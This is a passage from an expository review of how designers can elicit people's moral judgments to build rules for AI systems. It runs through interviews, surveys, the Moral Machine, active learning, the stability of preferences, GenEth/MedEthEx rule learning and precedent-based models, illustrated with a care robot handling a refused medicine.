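| State | Diagnosis | Norm given priority | Response |
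|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Critical and needed immediately | Preventing harm | Give the medicine now, with support if required |
| 1b | Critical but can wait up to two hours | Preventing harm | Give it or call for support within the two hours |
| 2a | Not critical | Respecting autonomy | Stand down and let the user carry on |
| 2b | Not critical, but the user keeps refusing | Respecting autonomy, up to a limit | Count the refusals and call for support at the limit |

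Each row then becomes part of a rule. Informants are supposed to supply the priorities in the third column. Townsend and colleagues would ask doctors, nurses, carers and patients, and they recommend John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. A nurse, for example, would choose as if she might be the patient. But the case is hypothetical and the paper leaves the interviews to future work, so the researchers set the priorities in the table themselves.

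Researchers in other fields have filled in ladders by interviewing experts, for example about how flight crews handle engine malfunctions, so the missing step is feasible. The interviewer could show a nurse each row and ask which medicines belong in it, whether two hours is right, and what would make the response wrong. The invented nurse's answer about low blood sugar would add a fifth state, in which the medicine is generally critical but the robot should not give it now.

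### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take far more time than surveys. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to a survey as a compromise, but a language model could also ask the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people about their preferences in three areas. One was moral reasoning, where the topic was when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases. The researchers then tested how well a model could use each person's answers to predict their decisions on new cases.

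The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote unaided or examples they labeled. Participants also said the questions took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

This last result is useful for finding defeaters, but if the model introduces a factor and the informant agrees that it matters, her answer may reflect the model's suggestion more than her own view. Designers should record which factors the informant raised herself and which the interviewer, human or program, suggested. Better predictions about stolen bread also don't show that a model would detect what an experienced nurse leaves out about insulin.

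### When people cannot state the principle they follow

The main doubt about all these methods is that people may follow a principle without being able to state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with three principles about harm:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by doing nothing.
- Harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm that is a foreseen side effect.
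- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

Participants in an online study rated how permissible it was to cause harm in a series of stories. The stories came in pairs that differed mainly in one of the three respects. People who judged the two stories in a pair differently then had to explain why.

About four in five gave an adequate explanation for the pairs on action, about three in five for those on touching, and only about a third for those on means and side effects. Most people whose verdicts fitted the means and side effects principle could not say what distinguished the two cases, so an interviewer who wrote down only their reasons would have missed the principle.

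Interviews are still useful, because people could usually explain two of the three principles. The stories were also about unfamiliar life-and-death choices, and a nurse has had more practice explaining decisions about medicines. But her practice may have made those decisions automatic and so harder to explain.

Eliciting a person's general moral theory, rather than their specific factors and exceptions, doesn't seem to help. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three tools to identify a user's moral theory so that a machine could follow it. One used questionnaires from psychology, another scenarios about values, and the third thought experiments. All three were acceptably easy to use but equally inaccurate, and the theory they assigned did not predict the users' judgments. With only 20 participants, the study could have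 missed a modest connection, but it gives designers little reason to elicit users' moral theories.

An interviewer can compare what people say with what they decide. If the nurse says that only the danger to the patient matters, the interviewer can describe two cases in which the man refuses his medicine and the danger is the same. In one, the robot would have to hold his arm to give the injection. In the other, it would hide the medicine in his food. If her verdicts differ, her rule must depend on something besides danger. The interviewer can then ask whether the reason is force, deception or something else, while making clear that she can answer "none of these".

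Another check is to leave one value blank and ask the informant to fill in the value that would make the options equal. Keswani and colleagues mention this for choices between two profiles. For the robot, the question might be how many hours' delay would make the harm of waiting as bad as the intrusion of giving the medicine now. Her answer can locate a threshold that she would struggle to state in the abstract.

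She may also notice a factor in her own verdicts that she rejects, such as being more willing to override patients who are rude to her. The interviewer should ask whether she wants the robot to do the same, since she may not defend every reason that explains her decisions. If she stands by two different verdicts but can't explain the difference, the designers should keep both cases and wait to settle the rule until they have asked about more cases.

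## Asking people to decide cases

The designers can build more cases from the factors the nurse named in her interview, and her verdicts on those cases show how the factors jointly affect her decisions.

### Building the cases

The designers start by choosing a few levels for each factor. For the refused medicine, they might distinguish critical medicines from non-critical ones, and a user who understands what he is refusing from one who doesn't. He might need the medicine now, within two hours or by tomorrow, and this might be his first, third or tenth refusal in a row. Combining these levels gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 situations, which a nurse could judge in one sitting. With the full set, the designers can check whether urgency changes her verdict only when the medicine is critical. They should leave out combinations that make no sense, such as a vitamin tablet that the user needs now.

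Stories from ordinary life are easier to imagine, but they give study designers less control. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 25 such stories to study when people accept queue-jumping at a deli, a bathroom and an airport. In one story, a man eating soup drops his spoon and wants a new one without waiting in line. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or a traveler's flight leaves in 20 minutes. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which draws on a version with a fourth setting and 403 participants, lists three ways the stories differ: how long the line would have to wait, how badly off the person would be without jumping it, and whether the person is defeating the purpose of the line. The third depends on whether the person wants the main thing people are queueing for and has already waited once.

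Factors in such stories tend to occur together. In the bathroom stories, the only person who has already waited wants to fetch a forgotten jacket, so the verdicts can't show whether an earlier wait would excuse someone who now wants to use the toilet. A set of stories covering every combination of factors would include that case.

### Asking for ratings as well as verdicts

Awad and colleagues had 301 participants after removing people who failed an attention check. Each participant judged the stories for one setting, answering yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off jumping the queue would leave the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last person in line, and the line as a whole. Finally, they rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation did the same.

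The share of people who accepted queue-jumping varied gradually from story to story, so a flat ban didn't describe their verdicts. The rule that a person may jump the queue if he doesn't want the main service didn't describe them either. The rating about everyone doing the same was the one most strongly related to the verdicts. The ratings for the first, middle and last person were so similar that one question could probably have replaced all three.

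Ratings can show whether informants disagree about facts or values, which was unclear in the case of the allergic dinner guest. If two nurses give different verdicts on a skipped antibiotic because they disagree about how much harm skipping it would cause, a doctor could settle the question.

But someone who disapproves of an action may rate its effects as worse to justify the verdict. Awad and colleagues had half of the participants give their ratings first and half give their verdicts first, and found no effect of the order on the verdicts in any of the 25 stories. So thinking about the consequences first doesn't seem to have changed people's verdicts. This doesn't show that people's views of the consequences produced their verdicts, and with about 100 people per setting, they could have missed a small effect of the order.

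### What each kind of question can reveal

A yes-or-no question about one action shows whether an informant would tolerate it. A nurse might accept the robot phoning her, waiting an hour or reminding the user again, so her answers wouldn't determine which of these the robot should do. A pairwise comparison makes her rank two actions, but it can hide that she finds both wrong. If the designers list several actions and ask her for the best, they get an instruction the robot can follow, provided the best action is on the list.

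The Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, shows how much the format can matter. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that 2.3 million people made 40 million decisions on the site. In each decision, the user chose which of two people or groups a car would kill in an unavoidable accident. The accidents varied on nine factors, and the researchers estimated from the choices how much each factor counted. People strongly favored humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favored women, fit people and people of high social status.

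Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that participants in the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore differences such as sex. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. Some participants had to choose which group the car should kill, and their answers closely matched those on the Moral Machine. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

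In *Reply to*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team accepted that the method can affect the results but criticized the wording, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as killing indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender, fitness and status, but on half of the questions its share was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. On lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

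The researchers' other evidence came from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each factor, where the middle position meant the car should ignore that factor. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for sparing humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally held up. For gender and fitness, where the forced choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common answer was equal treatment. The two methods clearly contradicted each other only on social status, where users favored high-status people in their choices but set their sliders for equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices.

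"Treat them equally" also leaves the car without an instruction. Paulo and colleagues argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics play no part in the decision, and that the car still needs a rule for what to do. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They offered 102 people one of these rules at a time as the third option. Staying on course was the most popular (76%), ahead of random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). The table compares their results with Bigman and Gray's:

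| Third option | Chose it over saving by age | Chose it over saving by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Follow a definite rule (average of the three) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain all of the change. Support for ignoring gender is high in every row, while support for ignoring age drops from a large majority to a minority. A designer could rely on the result for gender but would need to ask people more about age.

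Adding an option can also hide information. If nurses can always answer "phone me", most of them may choose it, and the designers won't learn what the robot should do when nobody picks up. The designers can offer every realistic option first, then remove the favorite and ask again. The second question forces a choice, but in a situation the robot could really face.

### Too many pairs to ask about

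Pairwise comparisons quickly become too numerous. Four factors with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 different patients, or profiles, which form 81 × 80 ÷ 2 = 3,240 pairs. In 1,215 of these pairs, one patient does at least as well as the other on every factor, so the choice is easy for anyone who agrees which levels are better. In the other 2,025, the factors conflict. Judging those at ten seconds each would take more than five hours, and adding a fifth three-level factor would multiply the total number of pairs by about nine.

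Researchers therefore ask about a sample of pairs. Drawing each factor's level at random covers the factors evenly, but many of the resulting pairs are easy to decide. They can instead pick difficult pairs by hand, but they may misjudge which pairs an informant will find difficult.

In active learning, a program chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Suppose a nurse thinks a certain medicine can be delayed, and the shortest delay she would call too long is between 1 and 16 hours. The program asks whether eight hours is too long. Either answer rules out half of the possibilities, and after three more questions the program has found her limit. But if she answers the first question wrongly, the program spends the other three searching the wrong half.

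When there are several factors, the program fits a model to the answers so far and uses it to choose an informative pair. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of choosing the pair. One program presents the pair whose two options the current model scores most nearly equally. The other, which is Bayesian, uses many sets of weights that could explain the answers so far, and presents a pair for which they predict different choices.

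Keswani and colleagues tested the programs on simulated informants, most of whom gave each factor a fixed weight. The informants considered between 3 and 15 factors and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers measured how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 new choices, and compared active learning with asking random questions. Active learning was more accurate as long as the informants had stable preferences and answered without error. The researchers then dropped active learning's assumptions one at a time.

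In one set of simulations, the informants changed their preferences partway through. Some switched to using only one factor, some from one factor to many, and some to completely new weights. With five factors, the Bayesian program usually recovered. It began to outperform random questioning within about ten questions when an informant switched early to using only her most important factor, and within about 20 when she changed her weights completely. With ten factors and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both programs often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they were still using answers that no longer applied.

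The programs also worked less well when informants didn't decide by adding up points. When simulated informants used "if, then" rules with only a few factors, active learning was no better than random questions and sometimes worse. With many factors, the Bayesian program was slightly better. Its advantage also shrank when the weight of one factor depended on another, or when informants used factors that the program didn't include. People used thresholds in the kidney interviews, which suggests that this is a serious problem for moral judgments.

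Random errors did less damage, and the amount depended on their source. If an informant had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on close calls, the Bayesian program still did better than asking random questions. If her weights varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage.

These results come from simulated people, so they show how active learning can fail but not how often it would fail with nurses. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers and using models that allow factors to interact. Designers should also include some random questions and keep them for testing. The close calls that a program seeks out are not typical cases, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases the robot will usually meet.

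### Asking the same question ten times

Researchers can repeat questions to measure whether people's answers are stable enough for these methods. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking online participants which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognize, the researchers swapped the patients' sides and changed the order of the factors.

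The first study used four factors with three levels each, and the second used five factors with more levels. Many participants dropped out, and the analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions. For each repeated pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured a person's stability as the share of times they made their more common choice. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

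On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided participants most, they did so between 86% and 90% of the time on average. Individuals ranged from always giving the same answer to splitting their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations:

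- **People answered too quickly.** The data didn't support this. On the three divisive pairs in the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer.
- **Too many factors differed at once.** This didn't fit either. In the second study, all five factors differed in the three least stable pairs, but they also differed in a pair on which people were 99% stable.
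- **The two patients were nearly tied.** The researchers estimated how many points each person would give each patient. When the two scores were closer, answers were less stable (a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs).

The third explanation has the best support, but the evidence is only a correlation. The scores also came from the same people's answers, so they aren't an independent measure of how close a choice felt.

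People may also have changed how they decided. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 74% or so for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers. To estimate how much, they repeated the process with an imaginary person who always followed the same rules, and the models' predictions matched for about 88% of pairs. This rough comparison suggests that real people's inconsistency accounts for much of the gap between 80% and 88%.

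The participants had no stake in the outcome, and most were in the United States. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or they might change their answers for different reasons. But the finding is still a problem for survey designers, because the close cases that reveal most about how an informant balances two factors are also the ones she is most likely to answer differently if asked again.

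### The most a model can achieve

If an informant doesn't always agree with herself, no model can match all her answers. Suppose she has one settled answer to each question but gives the other answer by mistake with probability *e*. The mistakes are independent of each other and equally likely on every question. When she answers the same two-option question twice, her answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

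chance of a match = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If her answers match 85% of the time, then her error rate *e* satisfies (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.85, which gives *e* = (1 − √0.7) ÷ 2, or about 8%. Even a perfect model, which always gives her settled answer, will match her single answers only about 92% of the time, because the rest are her mistakes.

Designers shouldn't put Boerstler and colleagues' figures into this formula, because their stability score compares each answer with the person's usual answer instead of comparing two answers with each other. A person who is 86% stable on a question gives her usual answer 86% of the time, so the ceiling for that question is 86%. Two of her answers would match only about 76% of the time.

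A model's accuracy should be judged against the ceiling set by participants' own errors. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from the same kidney survey to train models of individual participants. On answers the models hadn't seen, average accuracy was between 89% and 92%. If participants' error rate was about 8%, the ceiling was about 92%, and the best of these models had almost reached it. But most pairs in the survey were random, and many were probably easy. If participants made fewer errors on those pairs, the ceiling would be higher and the models further below it.

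Designers can raise the ceiling by asking each question more than once. With an error rate of 8%, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 2% of the time, so a perfect model would match it about 98% of the time. This works only if the mistakes are independent. An informant who remembers her first answer may repeat it even if it was wrong, so designers should leave several days between sessions and change the order of the questions.

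The calculation also assumes that she has a settled answer, and for close calls she may not. She may have changed her mind between sessions, or she may be indifferent and pick either patient. The designers of the kidney survey drafted a "flip a coin" button that would have let people express indifference, but left it out. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients still care who is chosen, even when the person deciding doesn't. If the nurse says on Monday that the robot should give the medicine and on Thursday that it should accept the same refusal, the robot's designers should show her both answers and ask what changed. She might name a factor they had missed, correct one of the answers, or say that either action is acceptable, and each reply would lead to a different rule.

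## Learning an explicit rule from judged cases

A robot can follow a nurse's verdicts on the 36 cases she judged, but it also needs a rule for cases she never saw. According to WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*, a funding document from Vienna, writing norms by hand in a formal language can be impractical. Machine learning is an alternative, but it leaves designers unsure what the system has learned and makes its decisions harder to justify.

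Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to avoid both problems. Their programs MedEthEx and GenEth learn from verdicts, but they produce a rule short enough to read, and designers can trace each part of it to the cases behind it.

### Scoring the actions

The method first scores each action on each duty with a whole number, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and zero if the duty isn't involved. In MedEthEx, an action scores −2 on preventing harm if it will probably lead to preventable severe harm, and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm.

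Autonomy has only three possible scores in MedEthEx, because the health worker never forces a treatment on anyone. Trying again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is under no outside pressure, and has no internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

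An ethicist then says which action is right, and for each duty the program subtracts the wrong action's score from the right action's. If the right action scores +1 on harm and the wrong one −1, the difference is 1 − (−1) = +2. The program stores the case as a row of these differences. It also stores the row with the signs reversed, as an example of a preference the rule must not produce.

### How the program finds a rule

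Both programs use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that fits every example in which some relation holds and no example in which it doesn't. Here the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one".

The rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth finds the clauses as follows:

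1. Set every minimum as low as it can go, so that the clause covers every row, including the reversed ones.
2. Raise the minimums step by step until the clause covers none of the reversed rows.
3. If this leaves out a row that the rule should cover, add another clause for it.
4. Stop when the clauses together cover every verdict and no reversed verdict.

The program raises the minimums only as far as the verdicts require, so it produces the least specific rule it can find that fits them. Such a rule also covers many cases nobody has judged.

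### A refused medicine, worked through

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson apply the GenEth program to a system that reminds a patient to take a medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when the patient refuses. GenEth starts with no duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases.

In the first case, the patient will come to harm if he skips the dose, and the ethicist says the system should notify. GenEth asks which feature makes the difference, and the ethicist answers that not notifying involves harm. The program infers a duty to minimize harm, and scores notifying +1 and not notifying −1. The difference is +2, and the reversed difference is −2. A minimum of −2 would cover both, so the program raises it by one. This gives the first rule:

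- An action is preferable if its harm difference is at least −1.

In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says not to notify. The feature here is benefit, and the right action lacks it, so GenEth suggests a duty to minimize benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program switches to a duty to maximize benefit. But now the right action does worse on the only duty involved, which can't be correct. GenEth asks what speaks for not notifying, and the ethicist supplies respect for autonomy, then adds it to the first case as well. The new rule has two clauses:

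- The harm difference is at least 1, *or*
- the harm difference is at least −1 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

In the next case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says to notify. Scored as before, notifying is 2 points better on benefit and 2 points worse on autonomy. The ethicist rejected notifying with the same numbers when the medicine offered mild comfort. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or identify a difference between the cases. The ethicist decides that the benefit is larger this time and widens the benefit scale, so that notifying scores +2 and not notifying scores −2. The program then adds a clause under which a benefit difference of at least 3 is enough.

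Another contradiction arises when the benefit is small but the patient doesn't respond at all. The ethicist wants the overseer to know about this, and adds a duty to maximize interaction. The table shows all four cases, with interaction set to 0 whenever the patient answers:

| Case | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the dose will cause harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
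| The medicine adds a little comfort | Don't notify | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Debilitating symptoms would vanish | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Small benefit, but no response | Notify | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Under the final rule, one action is preferable to the other if any of these is true:

- The harm difference is at least 1.
- The interaction difference is at least 1.
- The benefit difference is at least 3.
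- The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit, −1 for autonomy and −1 for interaction.

Suppose the patient now refuses a vitamin tablet that would make no noticeable difference to him. Only autonomy is involved, and not notifying is 2 points better on it. The differences are 0, 0, +2 and 0, which satisfy the last clause. For notifying, the autonomy difference is −2, which no clause covers. The system therefore does not notify, although no ethicist entered this case.

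### The rule that MedEthEx learned

MedEthEx came first, and its designers fixed the duties and scales in advance. It learned from four cases, including the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons. In another, a patient refuses a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms because he has heard untrue rumors about it, and the ethicist says to accept the refusal because so little is at stake. In the other two cases, the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind. One is a cancer patient who has convinced himself that he is free of cancer and refuses treatment that would give him a few more months. The other is a man with a large growth on his face who refuses simple surgery, apparently because of depression.

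MedEthEx learned from these cases the rule that a worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or the loss of a large benefit. In nine of the 18 possible cases, the refusal is fully autonomous and the worker accepts it. In the other nine, she accepts it in the two where no harm and at most a small benefit are at stake, and challenges it in the remaining seven.

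Anderson and colleagues say this supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to do good. The four training cases alone don't show this, because none of them involves a risk of harm without a loss of benefit. In the cancer case, the patient stands to suffer some harm and lose some benefit. A rule in which a point of harm counts the same as a point of benefit, and two points justify another attempt, would also fit all the verdicts on refusals that aren't fully autonomous. The support for Ross therefore depends on whether ethicists accept the learned rule's answers in the other 14 cases, which Anderson and colleagues treat as correct.

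Anderson and colleagues chose clauses because fixed weights couldn't express the relationships between the duties. The scores support this, since no positive weights fit both the cancer case and the antibiotic case. In the cancer case, the weights for harm and benefit together must exceed the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three times the autonomy weight must exceed four times the sum of the other two. But this conflict depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy would give the same answers as the rule in all 18 cases.

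### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, tested the program's rules by asking five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, which action was right in a series of dilemmas. They then compared the ethicists' answers with the program's, and called this an Ethical Turing Test. The dilemmas covered reminding patients about medicines, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

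The five ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. There must have been 28 questions altogether, since five people gave 140 answers, although the paper describes 28 "in each of the four domains". The project's ethicist agreed with the program every time, and the others disagreed on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

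About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from. The rules fit the verdicts in those cases by design, so these questions test only whether other ethicists agree with the verdicts. Their agreement matters because the method assumes a consensus. The remaining questions test whether the rules extend to new cases, but there were only about 11, across four domains.

The researchers also didn't specify how many answers had to match, beyond a "significant number". They suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would increase agreement. It might, but it could also steer the ethicists toward the features the program uses and away from features it lacks.

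The test can show that a rule usually gives the answer an ethicist would give, but not that the answer is right or that a nurse or patient would accept it. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx handles. Anderson and Anderson consider an autonomous system unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, but this dilemma is also the closest to the one the care robot faces.

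### Who chooses the duties and scores

Designers who fix the duties and scores in advance can build their own views into the rule. To address this, the Andersons' GenEth adds a duty or widens a scale only when a case requires it. After the first three medication cases, it had learned a rule for that dilemma equivalent to MedEthEx's. This shows that the program doesn't need to be given those duties in advance, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers were repeating their own earlier work.

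An ethicist still has to name each feature and choose its score. In the case of the unresponsive patient, for example, the ethicist added a duty of interaction. But a patient who says nothing hasn't refused anything, so the ethicist could instead have scored autonomy at 0 for both actions. That would have resolved the contradiction without a new duty and led to a different rule. Designers should record why the ethicist chose each score, and have a second person score the same cases independently.

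In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to scoring autonomy. They imagine a company that helps send an innocent manager to prison because this would benefit 10,000 other people. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if only one person benefited.

This wrongly assumes that the program adds up the scores. In MedEthEx, one clause gives priority to a fully autonomous refusal however much benefit is at stake. But under the final medication rule, a benefit difference of at least 3 decides the case whatever happens to autonomy. Applied to the manager, that rule would send her to prison. An ethicist could enter her case to make the program correct the rule, but would have to think of the case first.

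### Rules from a handful of cases

The Andersons argue that inductive logic programming suits ethics because cases with agreed answers are scarce. They call the answers it gives in new cases provisional. Their system GenEth prompts the ethicist for the kinds of cases it still lacks.

GenEth's driving example shows how badly a rule can fail outside its training cases. GenEth learned from six cases whether an automatic system should take control from the driver. Under the resulting rule, an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of several clauses, including being at least 1 point better at staying in the lane or at least 1 point better at preventing a collision.

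Suppose the driver is about to hit an object, and the system could avoid it only by leaving the lane. Taking control is better for preventing a collision, but not taking control is better for staying in the lane, so the rule ranks each action above the other. GenEth guarantees that the rule fits the cases people have entered, but not that it gives a single answer in every other case.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, but swerving around an object is an ordinary situation. Designers should run a learned rule on every combination of scores it allows, if there are few enough, and show the ethicist any combination for which it gives two answers or none.

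### Cases on which ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson defend learning only from cases on which ethicists agree, arguing that a machine shouldn't decide questions that ethicists dispute. They expect such questions to be less common for machines, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, the program can help find the reason. The ethicists may see different features in the case, score the same features differently, or give them different weight.

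Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. If ethicists disagree about whether the care robot should phone a nurse when a lucid man refuses his insulin, the robot will still either phone or not. The designers can make the safer action the default, but they would be settling the disagreement themselves and should say so.

Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. Their evidence is indirect, as they admit, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior. They propose to derive rules from a consistency test instead of intuitions. A person may act on certain reasons only if she can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he can get away with it fails the test,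 since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. The test doesn't require asking people for their judgments, but somebody still has to identify the real reasons for an action.

### Learning priorities from precedents

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have long built rules from individual decisions. A judge settles one case, and later judges must decide consistently with it. The philosopher John Horty turned this practice into a formal model. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) extends the model to collections of decisions that already conflict.

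In the model, each factor is either present or absent and favors one side. A decision records the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for it, which consists of one or more of the factors favoring the winning side. The decision ranks this reason above every combination of opposing factors in the case. Adding more factors in favor of the winning side can only strengthen the reason. In symbols, if *X* is the set of factors present and *R* is the winning reason, the decision ranks a set *V* on the winning side above an opposing set *U* whenever

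*U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Later decisions must not reverse any such ranking.

Suppose nurses are deciding whether the care robot should phone them when a man refuses a medicine. Two factors favor phoning: the medicine is critical, and the man is confused. Two favor leaving him alone: he refuses, and the medicine has given him side effects before. These are the nurses' decisions on three days:

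| Day | Factors present | Decision and reason | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Critical; refuses | Phone, because the medicine is critical | Critical above refuses |
| Tuesday | Critical; refuses; side effects | Leave him, because he refuses and has had side effects | Refuses and side effects above critical |
| Wednesday | Critical; confused; refuses | Leave him, because he refuses | Refuses above critical and confused |

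Tuesday's decision is compatible with Monday's, although the outcome is different. Monday's nurse ranked a critical medicine above a refusal, but nobody had yet compared it with a refusal and side effects together. If Tuesday's nurse had made the same decision but given the refusal as her only reason, she would have contradicted Monday's ranking.

The model rules out Wednesday's decision. A critical medicine already outranks a refusal, so a critical medicine and confusion together must outrank it too. The refusal is the only reason to leave the man alone, so the robot has to phone.

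On Thursday, all four factors are present. The earlier decisions leave both outcomes open, since nobody has compared the two full sets of factors. A nurse could decide either way, but she couldn't give the critical medicine as her only reason for phoning, because Tuesday's decision ranks it below a refusal with side effects. A robot that finds both outcomes open should ask a nurse and add her answer to the record. GenEth might have generalized from other cases to produce an answer, which could have been wrong.

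Nurses will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a nurse on another shift had decided Monday's case the opposite way, because the man refused. The original model can't handle such a record, because it assumes past decisions are consistent. Canavotto's version requires only that a new decision add no contradiction. If Monday's situation comes up again, either outcome is allowed. But leaving the confused man alone on Wednesday is still ruled out, because it would reverse a ranking that no earlier decision had reversed. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always allowed, and that the model never requires both outcomes at once.

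She also shows that checking a decision is feasible. With ten factors on each side, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of opposing reasons. Her shortcut is to compare the new decision with past ones, which takes at most 300 comparisons when there are 100 earlier decisions on each side.

A nurse may withhold insulin because it would be dangerous, while a robot's sensors report a glucose reading. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty argue for including factors that lie between the basic facts and the final issue, such as "low blood sugar". They are responding to Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist in AI and law, who argued that such factors play no part in how precedents constrain later decisions.

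To use the rankings, an agent needs them built into its reasoning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) draws on another of Horty's models, in which an agent has a set of facts, rules that lead from reasons to obligations, and an order of priority among the rules. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a talk by Canavotto on her work with Horty and Eric Pacuit applying the precedent model to a robot childminder. One attraction is that many people can build up the norms over time, each deciding the cases that come to them.

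Canavotto's results are proofs about the model, so they don't show whether nurses would find its constraints reasonable. Designers would also need the reason for each verdict, because two participants in the kidney interviews who chose the same patient for different reasons would produce different rankings. A survey that records only choices doesn't provide those reasons.

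## Fitting weights and priority orders to people's choices

Even when a survey records only choices and no reasons, designers can estimate how much each factor counted. A common starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. It gives every option a positive score *p*, and the chance that people choose option *i* over option *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

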